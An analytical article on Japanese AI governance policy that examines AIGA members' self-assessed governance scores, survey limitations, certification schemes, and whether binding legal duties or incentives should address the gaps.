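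The new duties would address only part of the objection to voluntary rules. They cover powerful AI that could cause major disruption by behaving unexpectedly or by helping criminals carry out cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. The working group left other risks to existing laws and guidelines. The new rules would probably not cover a recruitment service that treats applicants unfairly, and people who asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated images would still have to rely on companies to add them.

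## What the association's survey of its members shows

Since 2024, AIGA has asked its members to score their own AI governance with a questionnaire called AI Governance Navi (AIガバナンスナビ). It published results from a trial in 2024 and from full rounds in April and September 2025. Most of the companies that answered had written rules and put someone in charge of AI, but they had done less to build technical safeguards or let outsiders check their work.

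### How the questionnaire works

Members had complained to AIGA that government guidelines came without a roadmap and that leading companies' examples were hard to apply to themselves. AIGA therefore compiled a list of concrete steps from its own targets for members and from cases that companies had presented at its study sessions. Companies fill in the list themselves. In its November 2024 slides, AIGA names a public index for digital transformation, which companies also fill in themselves, as a model for how to use the list.

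Regular members choose whether to take part in the survey. They score themselves and send the results to AIGA, which analyses them and gives participants anonymised examples from other companies. *一般社団法人AIガバナンス協会におけるAI事業者ガイドライン活用事例* (Sakuma, 2026), a presentation to the communications ministry, lists 36 items in five areas.

| Area | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and processes | 6 | An AI policy; a procedure for high-risk AI |
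| Awareness and training | 5 | Knowing where the company uses AI; teaching staff about the risks |
| Organisation | 5 | Responsibility at management level; a procedure for incidents |
| Measures against particular risks | 10 | Proper use of personal data; technical defences against attacks |
| Transparency and accountability | 10 | Outside checks of technical risks; traceable data |

A higher score means more mature governance. Sakuma's slides separate the items that averaged at least 2.5 from those that averaged less, but they don't give the lowest and highest possible scores. An average of 2.51 would be just above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 5 but well below the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing areas and groups of companies than for judging how mature a company's governance is.

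The items cover most of the AI Guidelines for Business: the ten common principles (such as safety and fairness), the extra principles for advanced AI, the sections for developers, providers and users, and the advice to managers on setting up governance. They also cover the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that AIGA had wanted the study group to mention. A company can use one questionnaire to see roughly where it stands on several documents, though a high self-assessed score doesn't prove that it follows any of them. Both full rounds came before version 1.2 of the guidelines, so they can't show how members are dealing with what the ministries added in March 2026.

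### The April 2025 round

Thirty-five companies answered the survey in April, from industries including banking, insurance, telecoms, IT, infrastructure and manufacturing. All but one used generative AI. According to Sakuma's July 2025 slides, the overall mean score was 2.51. Written rules and organisation both averaged above 2.8, while transparency and accountability scored low, especially on outside checks.

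Companies had made some progress in addressing risks to personal data and copyright, but less on technical protection against misuse and attacks. One company said it assessed the risks of an AI system only before launch and was still considering regular checks afterwards. This is a serious gap, because a system may behave differently after developers update its model.

Ten companies had at least one use of AI whose output reached people outside the company without a human checking or correcting it. This can be reasonable, since a customer chatbot would be useless if an employee had to approve every answer. But without human review, a company has to rely on filters, testing and monitoring, which were among members' weakest areas. The figure would be much less worrying if these ten companies had better technical safeguards than the rest, but the slides do not show whether they did.

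### Why companies that don't develop AI scored lower

The 19 developers averaged 2.71, the 25 providers 2.58 and the 31 users 2.44. The groups overlap because most companies had more than one role. A telecoms company that builds a model, sells access to it and uses it in its own offices counts in all three groups, and its score raises the users' average as well as the developers'. The published figures therefore understate the gap between developers and other companies. If the averages weight each company equally, they imply that the 16 companies that did not develop AI averaged about 2.27, or 0.44 less than the developers.

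Among non-developers, AIGA reported an average score of 2.2 for companies that only used AI and 2.1 for those that both provided and used it.

Non-developers were especially weak on measures against particular risks. Sakuma suggested that companies that buy AI as an online service leave safety to the vendor and can add only limited safeguards themselves. The survey did not test this explanation, but one anonymous answer fits it well. That company had chosen models and services with built-in filters but had not installed any separate filtering tools.

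The questionnaire may also suit developers better. It covers tracing data and respecting intellectual property when collecting it, which are everyday problems for a company that trains models. A company that buys a translation tool may have little to do in either area. Developers also already employ engineers who can build safeguards. Both explanations are plausible, and AIGA would have to publish each group's scores by item to separate them.

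The low score of companies that provide AI without developing it is more worrying. These companies can build someone else's model into a service and sell it, so their customers bear the consequences if neither company has checked it properly. New York's chatbot for small businesses, which ran on Microsoft's Azure platform, shows why the vendor's safeguards may not be enough. A filter against abusive language would not have stopped the chatbot's illegal advice, because the wrong answers were politely worded. The city was much better placed than Microsoft to test answers about its own rules.

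### The September 2025 round

AIGA repeated the exercise in September with a slightly revised version of the questionnaire. The results hardly changed.

| Round | Companies | Overall mean | Companies with unreviewed output going outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (trial) | 15 | 2.70 | Not reported |
| April 2025 (version 1.0) | 35 | 2.51 | 10 |
| September 2025 (version 1.1) | 37 | 2.50 | 9 |

This time AIGA put each company in only one group, so a developer that also used AI counted only as a developer. That gave 21 developers, 7 providers and 9 users. Sakuma's December 2025 slides do not give averages for these groups, so it is unclear whether the non-developers had begun to catch up.

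According to the slides, most companies had trained employees in the rules and made clear who was responsible for AI. Many were still working out what skills their staff needed, or whether AI incidents required a separate procedure. Technical protection against misuse and attacks was incomplete, and companies still struggled with outside verification and with governance along the whole supply chain.

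The 15 companies in the trial scored individual uses of generative AI, such as a customer chatbot, rather than their governance as a whole. The trial is therefore not comparable with the later rounds, and the fall from 2.70 to 2.51 does not show that governance got worse.

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 can be roughly compared, since AIGA's slides list the same 36 headings for both. AIGA concluded that the overall pattern had not changed. But new companies joined in September, and the slides don't separate them from those that had answered before. With 37 companies, a change of 0.37 in one company's score moves the mean by 0.01, so the difference between the two rounds is not meaningful.

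AIGA does not appear to have published a 2026 round, and Sakuma was still presenting the September results to the communications ministry in February 2026. The April round took place before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, and the September round in the month the Act came fully into force. The scores are therefore a useful baseline, but they can't show whether the Act has changed anything.

### What the scores can support

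The 37 companies that assessed themselves in September were less than a third of the 126 members AIGA had two months later. They had joined an association devoted to AI governance and volunteered for the assessment, so they probably take the subject more seriously than most companies. Their weak areas are therefore likely to be at least as weak at other companies.

GameBusiness.jp's *AI利用ルール「運用済み」は管理層の35％、ルールがあっても半数近くは「守られているか確かめられない」* (2026) offers some outside support for this. It reports a survey of 328 desk workers in which 62.3% had no established rules on AI at work. Where rules existed, nearly half could not confirm that people followed them. Employees don't always know what rules their company has, so the survey is weak evidence about companies. But it does show why a good score for written rules is little evidence of what staff do.

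Self-assessed scores can also be too high or too low. A manager may overrate the company, while a company that looks hard for problems may find more of them and give itself a lower score. In January 2026, AIGA published a follow-up study on AI that enters a company unnoticed, for example when a supplier adds an AI feature to existing software or an employee uses a personal account. A company cannot score its controls over AI that it doesn't know it has. In its December slides, AIGA called for standards to assess governance objectively, which would address part of this problem.

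The Navi's 36 items measure procedures. None counts accidents, complaints or people harmed, so the results can't show whether voluntary governance makes AI safer. To find that out, researchers would need incident records from companies with high and low scores, including companies outside AIGA, and preferably from before and after the companies introduced their governance procedures.

In *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要*, the communications ministry (2026) reports a larger survey, with 120 responses from 112 companies that belonged to AIGA or four other associations. The company or department knew of the AI Guidelines for Business in 81% of the responses, but had used them in AI governance in only 46%. Awareness is probably lower among Japanese businesses in general, because members of these associations are more likely to know of the guidelines.

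### Incentives or binding duties

The ministry also asked companies to choose up to five aspects of AI governance they cared about most. Security came first with 67 mentions. There were 17 mentions of keeping records and information so that others could verify an AI system's decisions, and 6 of explaining how the company followed the guidelines' principles.

These answers, compared with the Navi scores, suggest that the weak areas have different causes. Companies care about security but lag in technical defences, so they probably need expertise, tools and examples, some of which guidance can provide. Few companies treat transparency as a priority, and more guidance is unlikely to change this unless they also have a reason to act on it. The two surveys covered different sets of companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

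AIGA sees the scores as a reason for patience and support. It expects the weak areas to improve as companies gain experience with AI and their responsibilities become clearer. If so, detailed legal requirements now might lock companies into the wrong methods. AIGA made this prediction after both rounds, and five months was too short to test it. In Sakuma's November 2025 slides, the results come shortly before the call for rewards.

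Certification could become one such reward, and it would add an outside check. The Japan Deep Learning Association, another industry body, now certifies companies on whether they know what AI they use, have a unit responsible for risk, assess risks and respond to them. A sponsored article, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, explains that the scheme concentrates on these core arrangements, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 also requires internal audits and management reviews. The narrower scope makes the scheme practical for small companies. But it mostly rewards organisational work, which AIGA's members already do best, and would put less pressure on them to improve their technical safeguards.

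The survey's best support for binding duties is companies' progress on personal data and copyright. AIGA described these as matters laid down in law, and companies handled them better than misuse and attacks, where they had more discretion. The laws may not be the whole reason, since companies have had many years to build privacy and legal departments, and defending a language model against attack is a newer and harder problem. Even so, the pattern is evidence against the view that legal duties only produce paperwork.

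An economic argument also supports transparency duties. A company that hires an outside auditor pays the bill and risks an embarrassing result, while much of the benefit goes to customers and the public. Companies acting only in their own interest will therefore commission too few audits. A large enough reward could correct this, but a duty would also reach companies that don't want the reward.

The government's planned amendment would do little about most of the gaps the survey found. According to 日本時事新聞, the November outline urges caution about extending its safety duties to companies that merely build a high-performance AI service into their own services. 日本時事新聞 also reported that an earlier draft relied on existing laws and soft law for users. If Sakuma is right that non-developers depend on their vendors, stronger safeguards by developers would protect non-developers too, but only against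 the extreme risks that the amendment covers.

A company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model would still have no new duty to check whether the chatbot's answers are correct. A developer's duties would suit the company badly because it can't retrain the model. A lighter duty to test the service for its intended use and tell customers the results would better address the weaknesses shown in the survey.
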